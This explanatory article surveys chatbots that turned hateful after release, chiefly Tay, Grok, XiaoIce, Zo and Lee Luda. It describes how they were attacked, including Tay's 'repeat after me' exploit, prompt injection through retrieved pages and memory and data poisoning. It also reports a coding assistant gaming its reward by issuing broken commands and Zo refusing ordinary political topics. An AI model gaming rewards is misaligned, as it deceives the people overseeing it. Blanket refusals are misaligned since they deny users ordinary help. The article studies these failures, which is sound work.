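# Public chatbots that turned hateful or harmful soon after release

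## What determines a chatbot's behaviour after release

Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental chatbot, on 23 March 2016 and apologised two days later for its offensive tweets, as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot already in public use on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler after its owner, xAI, updated the code that supplied Grok's instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

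Tay failed at launch, while Grok failed after an update to a working product. Such failures look alike to users, who see only the abuse, but they can have different causes because a chatbot has several parts and different people control them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, separates the model, which turns text into more text, from the system around it. For instance, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is the system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. The operator is the company that runs such a system and controls its instructions, filters and updates. The operator may not be the model's developer, as when a shop runs its customer service chatbot on a model that another firm trained.

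### The parts that shape a reply

A chatbot's weights are set before it receives any messages. Weights are the numbers in a model that determine how strongly one processing node affects another, and training adjusts them when the model makes mistakes. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples. Developers then refine the model by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, and by reinforcement learning, which uses a score called a reward signal to make some kinds of reply more likely and others less so. Much of a chatbot's persona, the character it presents in its replies, comes from this later training. Users cannot change the weights of a model that its developer keeps private, but anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain the copy, and its safeguards are easier to remove.

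Each conversation begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the operator to the model. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps use it to provide the current date and encourage certain formatting. Anthropic updates these prompts periodically, but the updates do not apply to customers who use Claude through the API, so two products with the same model weights can behave differently. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, and the new version applies to every conversation that starts afterwards.

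A model's context is all the text it reads when it writes a reply. This includes the user's message and everything already said in the conversation, and a user can change the context with a single line. On a social network, the conversation may be a public thread, so strangers' posts can enter the context too.

Many systems add retrieval, which means fetching outside text, such as web pages or posts, and placing it in the context. Retrieval lets an operator update the information a system uses without retraining the model, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) points out in a glossary of attacks on machine learning. It also lets anyone who writes a web page influence the model's output as soon as a search can find that page. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in text the model is given as source material, so that the model follows instructions from someone other than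 its user or operator. NIST attributes the weakness to combining untrusted text with a prompt that a more trusted party wrote. Because the operator's rules and a stranger's web page are in the same context, the model can treat a sentence in the page as a rule.

Some chatbots also have a memory, so text from one conversation can return in another. Atkins, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's*, studied how this happens in BlenderBot 2, a research chatbot from Facebook. A summarising model turned each message into a short plain-text note or marked it as not worth keeping. Before each later reply, a search ranked the notes and passed the top five to the model along with the recent conversation. The researchers succeeded in 114 of 150 attempts to plant a false claim in the notes. When they later asked about the topic, the chatbot was 328% more likely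 to state the false claim as fact if the claim was in its memory.

A chatbot's memory can become unsafe without an attacker. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) tested personalised agents, which keep files of notes and reread them later, and found that ordinary conversations left risky edits in those files. Conversations based on real users' chats did less harm than invented ones but still caused risky edits in every model tested.

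A note can affect more people when many users share one memory store. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, describe a memory service that makes anything one agent writes available to every connected agent, across users and models. Their company makes the service, so they have an interest in its success, but their results show how much memory can change a model's performance without changing its weights. In simulated bank customer service, notes from corrected failures raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from about 25% to 40%. Notes written by one model also improved another's results. A harmful note could likewise continue to affect behaviour after an operator replaced the model that wrote it but kept the memory.

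The model computes a reply from all this text, and an output filter may then block or replace that reply before the user sees it. The operator controls the filter and can change it quickly. On the day of Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI announced that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posted it (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*, 2025). However, a filter does not change the model, and it can catch only what its designers built it to detect.

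### Replies from a pool and replies written anew

Older chatbots often chose their replies from a pool of stored sentences rather than writing new ones. Their developers collected these sentences, sometimes from real conversations between people. A program scored how well each one would fit as a reply to the user's message and sent the best match. Such a chatbot can insult someone only if the pool contains an insult or a sentence that becomes insulting in the wrong context. Engineers can find the offending entry and delete it. But if the operator adds users' messages to the pool, the chatbot can repeat one user's abuse to another without being retrained.

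A language model generates its reply one word, or piece of a word, at a time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes how the model uses its weights to predict a likely next word from the words so far, with some randomness, so the same question may get different answers. A single reply, whether hateful or polite, is therefore weak evidence of a chatbot's usual behaviour. A generative model can also produce an insult that nobody ever wrote, so there is usually no stored sentence for an engineer to delete. However, NIST lists the extraction of training data among the known attacks on language models, so OpenAI's statement that its models keep no copies of their training data is too strong as a general claim about language models.

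### How users' words reach the weights

Most current chatbots do not learn from a conversation while it happens. A chatbot may avoid a mistake after a user corrects it because the correction is in the context, but a new conversation without the correction starts from the same weights as before. Developers freeze a model's weights at release and rarely update them because, as Tablan and colleagues explain, each update needs training equipment, risks damaging the model's existing abilities and requires new safety tests.

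User data can still enter later training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, but it does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation.

This delayed route is open to data poisoning, which means feeding a learning system bad examples so that it learns bad behaviour. *Optimus* (2025), which proposes a defence against toxic training data, describes several ways training data can become contaminated. An attacker can publish a contaminated dataset, post toxic conversations on forums that developers later copy, or pose as an ordinary user of a chatbot that trains on its recent conversations. Developers can also contaminate the data by accident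 when they gather text from forums where abuse is common. NIST uses the term "data poisoning" only when an adversary controls part of the training data, but accidental contamination can do the same damage to the model.

The delay can also be short. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the software company Cursor releases new weights for its coding assistant, Composer, as often as every five hours. The company collects users' reactions, converts them into reward signals, adjusts the weights, runs automated tests and releases the result. In one comparison, users sent 3.13% fewer follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction.

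This is a feedback loop, in which a chatbot's output or users' reactions to it become input that shapes its later output. Composer soon exploited flaws in its reward signal. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the assistant issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoid a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Engineers corrected the scoring in both cases. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks hard to sustain, because people with work to finish notice when the assistant fails them. The argument is more convincing for code, which either runs or does not, than for conversation, where a user may reward a reply for being pleasant, so that sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests, can earn good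 scores for a long time.

### Three kinds of value drift

Value drift is a change after release in the values a chatbot's replies express. The term refers to what the replies favour and condemn, whether or not the chatbot has an inner life. Lasting change is drift stored in the weights or in shared memory, so it also affects users who did nothing to cause it. Operator change comes from new instructions or settings and ends when the operator removes them. Context-bound change comes from the text in one conversation or thread and ends when that text is gone.

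| Kind of drift | Do users who did nothing see it? | Does it appear unprompted in a new conversation? | Does it stop when an input is removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | Yes | Yes, though perhaps only on some topics | Not without retraining the model or clearing the shared memory |
| Operator change | Yes | Yes, though perhaps only on some topics | Yes, with the old instructions or settings back in place |
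| Context-bound change | No, unless they join the same thread | No | Yes, once the text is gone |

Looking for unprompted abuse also screens out cases that involve no drift. A chatbot that writes insults only when asked may have done so since its first day, in which case the fault is a weak safeguard that users have just discovered.

Some cases fit more than one category. A note in one user's private memory outlasts the conversation that produced it but affects no other users. A poisoned web page may reach thousands of users through retrieval but stop affecting the chatbot once the operator blocks it. For this reason, removing inputs one at a time is the most informative of the checks. xAI's engineers used this method on Grok's instructions in July 2025.

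Suppose a garden shop runs a chatbot on a model it rents from a developer, and one Monday a customer complains that the chatbot called him an idiot. The staff search the weekend's conversations and find insults in dozens of them, sent to people who had asked politely about delivery times, so the customer's own messages cannot be the cause. If the insults had appeared only in his conversation, after he had sent forty abusive messages, context-bound change would have been the likely explanation.

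Next they ask the chatbot when the shop closes. Because replies vary at random, they ask fifty times, each time in a new conversation, and get eleven insults. Nobody asked for rudeness, so the chatbot is not playing a part at a customer's request.

The staff then remove inputs, starting with a line calling for cheeky banter that the manager had added to the system prompt on Friday. They restore Thursday's prompt, repeat the fifty questions and get no insults, which points to an operator change. If the insults had continued, they would have switched off the retrieval of customer reviews, in case an abusive review was influencing the replies, and then emptied the memory that all customers share. If emptying the memory had reduced the insults, that would have shown a lasting change in the memory. If the insults had continued after every removal, that would have pointed to the weights, and the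 shop would have had to ask the developer whether it had updated the model over the weekend.

### Two readings of the failures

Finding the input that set off a failure does not fully explain why the model responded as it did. The manager's line asked for banter, and another model might have answered with harmless jokes. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported that xAI gave a similar explanation for Grok, blaming a faulty system prompt and not the underlying model. But on 12 July 2025 Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt and that the problem was in the foundation model (reproduced in Maginative, 2025).

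A chatbot that turns hateful after release may have had stable values that training, instructions or users then changed. If so, its replies before the failure should have expressed much the same values in every context. Alternatively, the chatbot may never have had stable values, and its politeness may always have depended on a polite context. In that case, varying the context earlier would have revealed the hateful replies sooner.

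Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, give each reading some support. They kept the weights of three openly available models fixed and had another model play a user for ten turns. Without any steering, all three models leaned towards concern for everyone's welfare over personal power, and towards independence over security. When the simulated user argued for power, the first leaning reversed. When it argued for security, the second leaning, which had been stronger at the start, weakened but held. The researchers measured these leanings from the models' internal activity, which may not match their replies. Even so, the result suggests that stability is a matter of degree, and that a few messages may reverse a model's leaning on one value but not on another.

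## Microsoft's Tay, 2016, and the chatbots Microsoft ran before and after it

When Microsoft launched Tay, it already ran a popular chatbot in China, XiaoIce. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that about 40 million people there were using it. XiaoIce's success made Microsoft wonder whether a similar program would appeal to people in a very different culture, so it tried one in the United States with Tay. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes Tay as a chatbot with the persona of a woman aged 18 to 24, which used slang and emojis, told jokes, shared horoscopes and commented on selfies. Microsoft had trained it partly on banter from a few improvisational comedians.

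### Sixteen hours online

Tay posted its first tweet on the morning of 23 March 2016. People could also talk to it on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe, but its replies on Twitter (now X) were public. Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11:00, users of /pol/, a section of the anonymous forum 4chan where people enjoy provoking outsiders, opened a thread about Tay. They baited it for almost six hours, more or less at random and with no sign that they knew how it worked. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would copy whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, somebody posted instructions on /pol/.

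Tay signed off shortly after midnight, about 16 hours after its launch. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that it posted more than 96,000 tweets, an average of about 100 a minute. They included Holocaust denial, calls for genocide and abuse of Zoe Quinn, a game designer whom online harassers had often targeted. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst tweets, which may be why Neff and Nagy report only about 93,000 on the account a month later.

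Lee apologised on 25 March and promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later Tay was tweeting again. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (bot)* (2020), it posted a few remarks about drugs and then got stuck tweeting several times a second that someone was going too fast. Each of these tweets mentioned Tay's own account name, so they filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took Tay offline again and said it had put the chatbot online by accident during testing. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) instead states that Microsoft released a patched version, which went wrong in the same way. Microsoft's explanation seems more likely, because the company had little reason to relaunch Tay so soon after Lee's promise, and a chatbot replying to itself looks like an unfinished test.

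### What Microsoft disclosed

Lee wrote that Microsoft had planned and implemented "a lot of filtering", carried out user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. He said a group of people had then exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack. Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", and Lee accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing the possibility.

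New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* offers some outside evidence of the filtering. It notes that Tay gave safe, prepared answers about Eric Garner, a Black man whom New York police killed in 2014. Tay's website also said that Microsoft had cleaned and filtered the public data used to build Tay. But a list of delicate topics does not stop a chatbot from storing whatever else users write. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) finds that Tay's main fault was the lack of a filter to decide whether a message was fit to learn from. Lee's statement is compatible with this criticism, because he did not say what the filtering covered.

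The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) pointed out that he did not identify the vulnerability either. Microsoft's explanation had also changed over two days. In a statement on 24 March, it said that some of Tay's replies were inappropriate "as it learns", which suggests that users had changed the chatbot. In another emailed statement, it said that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills". By 25 March it was blaming a vulnerability, which could mean a faulty feature at least as easily as a chatbot corrupted by what it had learned. Microsoft has never published the records that would show which description was right.

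### Teaching or dictation

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning usually treat Tay as a case of data poisoning. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of such attacks, cites it as proof that poisoning happens outside the laboratory. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), another survey, repeats that Tay was supposed to learn language from users and learned offensive statements instead. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (December 2025) uses Tay to introduce the danger that troll farms will contaminate the web pages that language models train on.

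The fullest version is a case study entitled "Tay Poisoning", reproduced in Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*. It describes a feedback loop in which Tay used its conversations as training data, Twitter users coordinated to exploit this, and the poisoned data led Tay to generate more abuse. The case study belongs to a catalogue of attacks that Microsoft released in 2020 with the research organisation MITRE and other partners (Microsoft, *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think*, 2020). Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* adds that Microsoft drew on its own experience with Tay for the catalogue. Microsoft's involvement gives the case study more authority than a passing mention in a survey, but its only listed sources are Lee's apology, which does not mention poisoned training data, and a magazine article. It may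 therefore contain no inside knowledge.

In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer argued for a much simpler rival explanation, that users had dictated the offensive tweets word for word. Ottenheimer reported analysing tens of thousands of tweets and finding that dictation was almost always the cause. The attackers then took screenshots of Tay's replies without the commands that produced them, so Tay seemed to be expressing an opinion. The Verge also searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had told it to repeat.

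Alex Kantrowitz, a BuzzFeed reporter, gave a similar account in NPR's *Internet Trolls Turn A Computer Into A Nazi* (2016). He said that Microsoft had programmed a repeat-after-me game, and that people turned to it when they grew frustrated trying to get bigoted answers to their questions. If so, hours of baiting had not made Tay reliably hateful, which suggests that it did not simply absorb whatever its users told it.

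Thomas at first combined the two explanations, writing in the original blog post that the dictated phrases had entered Tay's language system and resurfaced in later conversations. Thomas withdrew that claim after searching for examples and finding none. A second post, Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), suggested that the "repeat after me" command was left over from ALICE, an open-source set of chatbot rules. The evidence is weak, because the online version of ALICE that Thomas tried repeated text after "repeat this" but answered "repeat after me" with three dots. Thomas also had no access to Tay's code. According to Wikipedia, it is not publicly known whether Microsoft built in the ability to repeat phrases or Tay acquired it some other way.

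### Tweets that nobody dictated

Users did not dictate everything Tay posted. In the best-known example, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, whom it described as the inventor of atheism. The Verge called the conversation unremarkable up to that point. A retrospective in the AI Incident Database treats the reply as proof that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language and was using it unprompted.

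That conclusion goes too far. Thomas read the same tweet as an ordinary mistake by a program that draws on a large body of text and connects names without understanding them. Tay might have written it without any trolls around. Ottenheimer doubted that the conversation was innocent and described it as part of an attack.

Tay also contradicted itself. It praised the transgender celebrity Caitlyn Jenner in one tweet and denied that she was a woman in another, and nobody had asked it to repeat either remark. It attacked feminism and also said it loved feminism. A chatbot that borrowed phrases from thousands of quarrelling users would behave like this, but so would one whose phrases came from public data collected before launch. The contradictions are therefore good evidence that Tay had no settled views for its users to corrupt, but not evidence of whether Tay picked up the hostile phrases before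 or after launch.

Users also exploited Tay's ability to comment on pictures. When they sent it photographs of Hitler, it captioned them with the kind of compliment it might have given a selfie. Users did not need to dictate these captions or teach Tay anything to get them.

Microsoft may also have changed Tay's replies during the day. Some users tried to win Tay's support for Gamergate, an online campaign notorious for harassing women in the video game industry, and at one point it appeared to agree with them. Later it answered questions about Gamergate with a few nearly identical statements that condemned the campaign and supported equal treatment. The Washington Post suspected that Tay's staff had stepped in. If so, they changed the values Tay expressed while the attack was still under way, in the opposite direction from the trolls.

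The three checks for value drift give different results for these tweets:

| What Tay posted | Did users who did nothing see the change? | Did it appear unprompted? | Did it stop when an input was removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictated abuse | Only by reading other people's exchanges | No | Yes, as far as outsiders could tell |
| Compliments on pictures of Hitler | Only by reading other people's exchanges | No, someone had to send the picture | Probably |
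| The reply about Gervais | Apparently | Yes | Unknown |
| Contradictory remarks about Jenner | Unknown | Partly, since users raised the name | Unknown |
| Standard answers against Gamergate | Yes, if they asked about it | No | Unknown |

The dictated abuse, which seems to account for most of the worst tweets, involved no value drift. Tay would probably have copied the same sentences in its first minute online if someone had known the command. The reply about Gervais looks more like lasting change, but one odd sentence from a program that produced about 100 tweets a minute is weak evidence. The poisoning explanation may still be partly true, but nobody outside Microsoft has shown that it is, and the machine-learning literature has relied on it more confidently than the published evidence allows.

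How far one user's abuse of Tay could spread depended on how the chatbot "learned". On launch day, one of its developers told BuzzFeed that the more you talked to Tay, the smarter it got about how to speak to you (Walker, 2016). This could describe a private profile for each user, in which case one person's abuse would not have reached anyone else. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, described a broader process in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016). Hammond wrote that Tay recorded strings of words from its conversations, cut them up and reassembled them in both personal replies and public tweets, and thought "learning" too grand a word for this. Still, abuse kept in such a shared store would be a lasting change to Tay.

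Microsoft could settle the question if it kept the right records. Its engineers would run the garden shop's test of repeated innocent questions on two copies of Tay, one from the morning of 23 March and one from midnight. If only the midnight copy produced abuse, something that happened during the day had changed it. The engineers could then delete the day's messages from Tay's store and repeat the test. They could also use conversation logs to measure what share of the abuse users had dictated, including abuse in tweets that Microsoft deleted and in private chats that outsiders never saw. Tay's return on 30 March can't replace this test, because Microsoft had been working on Tay for a week and has not said what it changed.

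### *Bot or Not?*

An earlier and much smaller case shows a chatbot learning racist language from its users. In 2014 Anthony Garvan released *Bot or Not?*, an online game in which players chatted with a random partner and guessed whether it was a person or a program. The program reused phrases from its past conversations. According to a Washington Post article republished by NDTV, Garvan greeted the program after the game became popular on Reddit, and it answered with a racial slur. Players' comments revealed that a handful of people had worked out how it chose its words and had flooded it with racist messages.

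Garvan had not provoked the reply, which came at the very start of a conversation. When he removed the slurs from the program's phrases, the problem at least partly went away. Only a few people had caused a lasting change in the program's replies, through a pool of sentences that all players shared. Garvan could be sure of the cause because he had access to the program and its data. He also altered the game so that it gently mocked anyone who tried to put the slurs back.

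The same article describes an embarrassment for Coca-Cola that involved only repetition. The company ran a campaign that automatically turned unkind tweets into cheerful pictures made of text. Staff at Gawker set up an account that tweeted passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, and Coca-Cola's account republished several. Both mechanisms had failed in public before Microsoft launched Tay, and the people responsible had already explained one of them to the players or readers concerned.

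Garvan published his full account on 24 March 2016, the day after Tay's launch, so it came too late to warn Microsoft. He thought both projects failed because their makers were so taken with the power of data that they forgot it comes from a deeply flawed world.

### An extra duty of care

*Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) argues that developers owe the public more care when their software learns from it. The paper defines learning software as software that changes its program in response to its interactions. Ordinary software does not change itself after release, so when users report a fault, some of the engineers understand the code well enough to find the cause and repair it. Learning software keeps changing, and if it contains a neural network, even its developers may not know which part of it produced a particular sentence.

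Miller and colleagues conclude that developers of learning software should expect it to behave in ways nobody predicted. Because developers know this before release, not knowing what a program will do is no defence for releasing it. Miller and colleagues want developers to control the environment in which such software first learns, to be open about what they do not understand, and to test and filter more than they would for other products. They also call for better regulation, including something like the review boards that approve university experiments on people. They think such a board would probably have objected to Tay.

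They also criticise Microsoft's conduct on the day. They think staff should have monitored Tay for at least the first 24 hours and kept its offensive replies from the public. The attackers would then not have known whether they had succeeded. Tay was sending 100 tweets a minute, so if each took three seconds to check, five people would have had to work without a break. But Microsoft controlled how fast Tay tweeted, and could have slowed it to a rate its staff could manage.

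The argument is weak where it relies on Tay as an example of learning. If most of the abuse came from a fixed command, Tay failed the way ordinary software fails. Thomas blamed poor quality control, meaning that someone at Microsoft should have found the command and removed it before launch. That criticism would not require a new ethical duty. *Bot or Not?* is a better example of what worries Miller and colleagues, and so is Composer, the coding assistant that Cursor keeps retraining on users' reactions. Miller and colleagues' demand for close monitoring holds whichever explanation of Tay is correct.

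Hammond listed several fixes that others had proposed within a week of Tay's launch: giving it a list of words to avoid, stopping it from learning from a single user, keeping newly learned material out of its public tweets, or having a person moderate its output. He thought these would only hide the real problem, that Tay could not tell when someone was playing with it. He wanted it to recognise manipulation and publicly name the culprit. This might have shamed some users, but people collecting screenshots for /pol/ might have enjoyed the attention. Later developers tried less public methods. In 2022, for example, Meta tested ways to discount abusive users' feedback for BlenderBot 3.

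### Who was to blame

Many people held the attackers responsible. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* attributes Tay's replies to a coordinated effort by some of the people who talked to it. Thomas's timeline supports at least part of that description, since users posted exact instructions on /pol/. The dictation account strengthens the case against the attackers, because it means they wrote the hateful sentences themselves, knew what the sentences meant and chose to publish them through Tay.

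It also makes Microsoft's mistake look more basic. The company had let strangers publish almost any text under its name, on a network already notorious for harassment. Neff and Nagy quote the critic Caroline Sinders, who said a chatbot has a design flaw if people can teach it to be racist, and Quinn, who wrote that designers have failed if they do not ask how someone could use their product to hurt people. Designers have a duty to expect attackers, even though the attackers are also to blame. Miller and colleagues had similarly argued in 2008 that designers, buyers, trainers and anyone who deploys such a program share responsibility for the harm it does.

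Neff and Nagy studied how Twitter users understood the episode. They collected 1,000 tweets about Tay's actions and personality, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016, and sorted them by theme. Some users saw Tay as a victim, describing it as a mirror of society or a naive creature that bad people had corrupted. Several of them blamed millennials, the generation Tay imitated. Others saw Tay as a threat and compared it to the murderous machines in science fiction films.

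Neither view satisfied Neff and Nagy, because the first treats technology as neutral until people misuse it and the second leaves people with no control over it. They proposed the term "symbiotic agency" for what users and software do together when each affects what the other can do. In a dictated tweet, for example, the user supplied the words, and Tay supplied a large audience and the impression that a machine had come to believe them. The term does not help much in assigning blame, because it describes a joint action without dividing responsibility for it. Neff and Nagy's study shows the range of users' reactions but not how common each one was, and they did not set out to explain how Tay worked.

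### XiaoIce: the same idea with a filtered pool

XiaoIce reused its users' conversations on a far larger scale than Tay did. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team began with conversations from public websites and, after the launch in May 2014, added XiaoIce's own chats with its users. By May 2018 these chats had supplied more than 30 billion pairs of messages and replies, and XiaoIce took 70% of its replies from them.

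The team filtered every pair before adding it to the pool. Software labelled each pair with its topic, the emotions it expressed and what the team knew about the speaker. The team kept only pairs whose reply was empathetic and suited XiaoIce's persona, and removed inappropriate content, personal information and spelling mistakes. When a user wrote something, the system retrieved up to 400 possible replies from the pool. A neural network trained on the same filtered pairs could write up to 20 more, and the system ranked the candidates to choose one.

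To design XiaoIce's persona, Microsoft's team labelled millions of users as desirable or undesirable models for it, according to whether their conversations contained swearing, bullying or other inappropriate language. Most of the desirable ones were young women, so the team made XiaoIce a reliable, affectionate 18-year-old girl. The filter would reject an abusive sentence partly because it did not fit this persona. Tay also had a young woman's persona, but a persona helps prevent abusive replies only if the system checks replies against it.

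XiaoIce's record is evidence against the view that chatbots that learn from the public must end up like Tay, but it counts less against Miller and colleagues, whose first demand was for control over what such software learns. However, Microsoft's staff wrote this description of their own product in 2018, and it may not match XiaoIce as it was in 2016. It also gives no information about which of these filters Tay had.

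XiaoIce also had a different audience, since it talked to people mainly on Chinese services such as WeChat, which were less public than Twitter. If a user tricked it into saying something hateful, usually nobody else would have seen the reply, whereas Tay's users could show such replies to the world at once. Neff and Nagy argue that the outcomes differed because of how the software interacted with its surroundings, and they write as if both chatbots ran much the same code, which nobody outside Microsoft can confirm. The two also differed in language, age and perhaps filtering, so comparing them cannot show how much the audience mattered.

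Even XiaoIce's success is hard to measure. Lee gives a figure of 40 million users in March 2016, while Neff and Nagy cite 20 million registered users for the same year. Zhou and colleagues claim 660 million by 2018, across five countries. These numbers all appear to originate with Microsoft. The lack of public scandals may also mean only that private conversations are less visible to outsiders.

### Zo and the price of silence

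Microsoft released Zo, Tay's successor, in December 2016. The Hustle's *Why, though?* reports that Zo refused to discuss anything with even remotely political connotations. It would not talk about the Middle East, for instance, even when a user said they lived there.

This kind of harm differs from Tay's and is less likely to make the news. Tay insulted people in public, whereas Zo treated part of some users' ordinary lives as unfit for conversation. Banning a whole topic protects the operator most reliably, because the chatbot never gives an offensive reply that journalists could publish, but the ban treats people who happen to live near a controversy the same way it treats trolls.

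*Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) explains that XiaoIce could also decline to respond when any answer would require it to give an opinion on a delicate subject. One of the design guidelines behind this choice was that developers should respect relevant cultural norms. These norms vary between countries, and people within a country disagree about them, so the operators of these chatbots had to decide which opinions were too delicate to express.

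Some users objected when they thought this was happening to Tay. After its answers about Gamergate became uniform, they started a campaign called "#JusticeForTay" to protest against what they took to be editing by Microsoft's staff. Quinn would presumably have considered the change a late repair rather than censorship, as they did. Both had only the same handful of nearly identical tweets to judge from, and a user who gets no reply at all has even less. Users can't tell from a chatbot's refusal to discuss politics whether its operator wants to prevent abuse, avoid embarrassment or satisfy a government.

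## Lee Luda in South Korea, 2020 to 2021

Like XiaoIce, the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda took its replies from stored sentences, but Luda's came from people's private messages. Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, launched Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 and suspended it on 12 January 2021. Both dates appear in *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (채, 2021), an interview with the company's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn. Luda had the persona of a 20-year-old female student. The Korea Times (2021) reported that it attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, over 80% of them teenagers. Kim later put the total at 820,000.

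### Where the sentences came from

Scatter Lab already ran two apps, Science of Love and Text At, that collected conversations from KakaoTalk, a popular South Korean messaging service. People gave Science of Love their chats and paid it to analyze how much affection the messages showed, as Bu explained in *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues (Comprehensive)*. The company then used these chats to build Luda.

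Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarises what the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, found when it investigated. Scatter Lab trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users. It also put about 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a reply database, and Luda answered each user by selecting one of them. (The Korea Times gave a figure of 100 billion training messages, which is probably a slip, since Scatter Lab itself claimed about 10 billion.)

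This design helps explain why Luda seemed so human. A real young woman had written each reply, usually to someone she knew well. But people are less guarded in private messages than in public, and the pool contained whatever these women had written.

### How the pool could produce a hateful reply

According to Bu, Luda expressed disgust when users asked about lesbians, Black people and subway seats for pregnant women. When a user asked about being disabled, it replied that death was the only option. Outsiders cannot trace these replies to the original messages, but the database could have produced them in two ways.

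In the first case, the original message was prejudiced. For example, a woman tells her boyfriend that lesbians disgust her, and one of them later uploads the chat to Science of Love. Scatter Lab copies her sentence into the database. Months later, a stranger asks Luda about lesbians, the model scores the woman's sentence as a good match, and Luda sends it.

The second way doesn't require a prejudiced message in the database. Suppose a friend asks a student what she will do if she fails an exam, and she jokes that she will just have to die. The database stores her joke without the context of the exam. When a user asks Luda what happens if someone is disabled, the model may select the joke because the question resembles the friend's. In the same way, it could use a remark about a cockroach to answer a question about lesbians.

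To prevent offensive replies, Scatter Lab had tested Luda on about 2,000 people for six months and banned it from using biased and violent words found in their conversations. Kim admitted that the list of banned words was too short for 820,000 users, who found many more ways to draw out discriminatory remarks. However, a longer list would not have caught the exam joke, which contains no slur and names no group. Kim similarly said that the sentence "I don't like that person" is harmless in some conversations and discriminatory in others.

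Staff also could not easily have checked the database by hand. At three seconds a sentence, one person would need about 40 working years to read 100 million sentences, and would still not know which user messages Luda would use each one to answer. A better safeguard would have been to check each reply together with the user's message just before Luda sent it.

Luda could fail in either of these ways without learning anything from its users. There is no sign that users' abuse had reached the model's weights or the database. On 8 January, four days before the suspension, Kim wrote that Scatter Lab was still preparing to train Luda towards better conversations and expected the first results by the end of March. Asia Economy reported that experts compared Luda to Tay, but they attributed Tay's remarks to indoctrination by users.

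Luda's database already contained its hateful replies, such as those about lesbians, when the first users arrived on 23 December, so the replies were probably not a result of value drift. Over the next three weeks, more people asked Luda a wider range of questions. Some users may also have steered Luda within a single conversation, since their earlier messages could affect which sentence fitted best, but that would be a context-bound change.

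Users who set out to provoke Luda were not solely to blame for its offensive remarks, because it could also offend without provocation. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, studied 639 conversations that users posted on a Luda fan forum between 1 and 8 January 2021, before trolls arrived there in large numbers. In some of them, Luda raised a controversial subject first, although the user was not testing it, and the astonished users told the forum about it. The study does not give a number for these cases, so it does not show how often this happened.

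### Sexual abuse by users

News coverage often reported Luda's hateful replies together with two other problems, users' sexual harassment of the persona and the collection of KakaoTalk chats. Choi's headline, *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?*, for example, lists all three. The harassment would have been a problem even if Luda had never expressed a prejudice.

Cho and colleagues classed 14% of the forum conversations as sexual perversion or harassment and almost 10% as hate speech or talk of controversial social issues. Friendly and romantic conversations were more common, at 42%. In about a tenth of the sample, users treated Luda as a dating game or tried to "tame" it, meaning make it submissive. Some avoided explicit words so that the company's safety system would not penalise them. These percentages may not hold for all 820,000 users, because people chose which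 conversations to post and may have preferred shocking ones.

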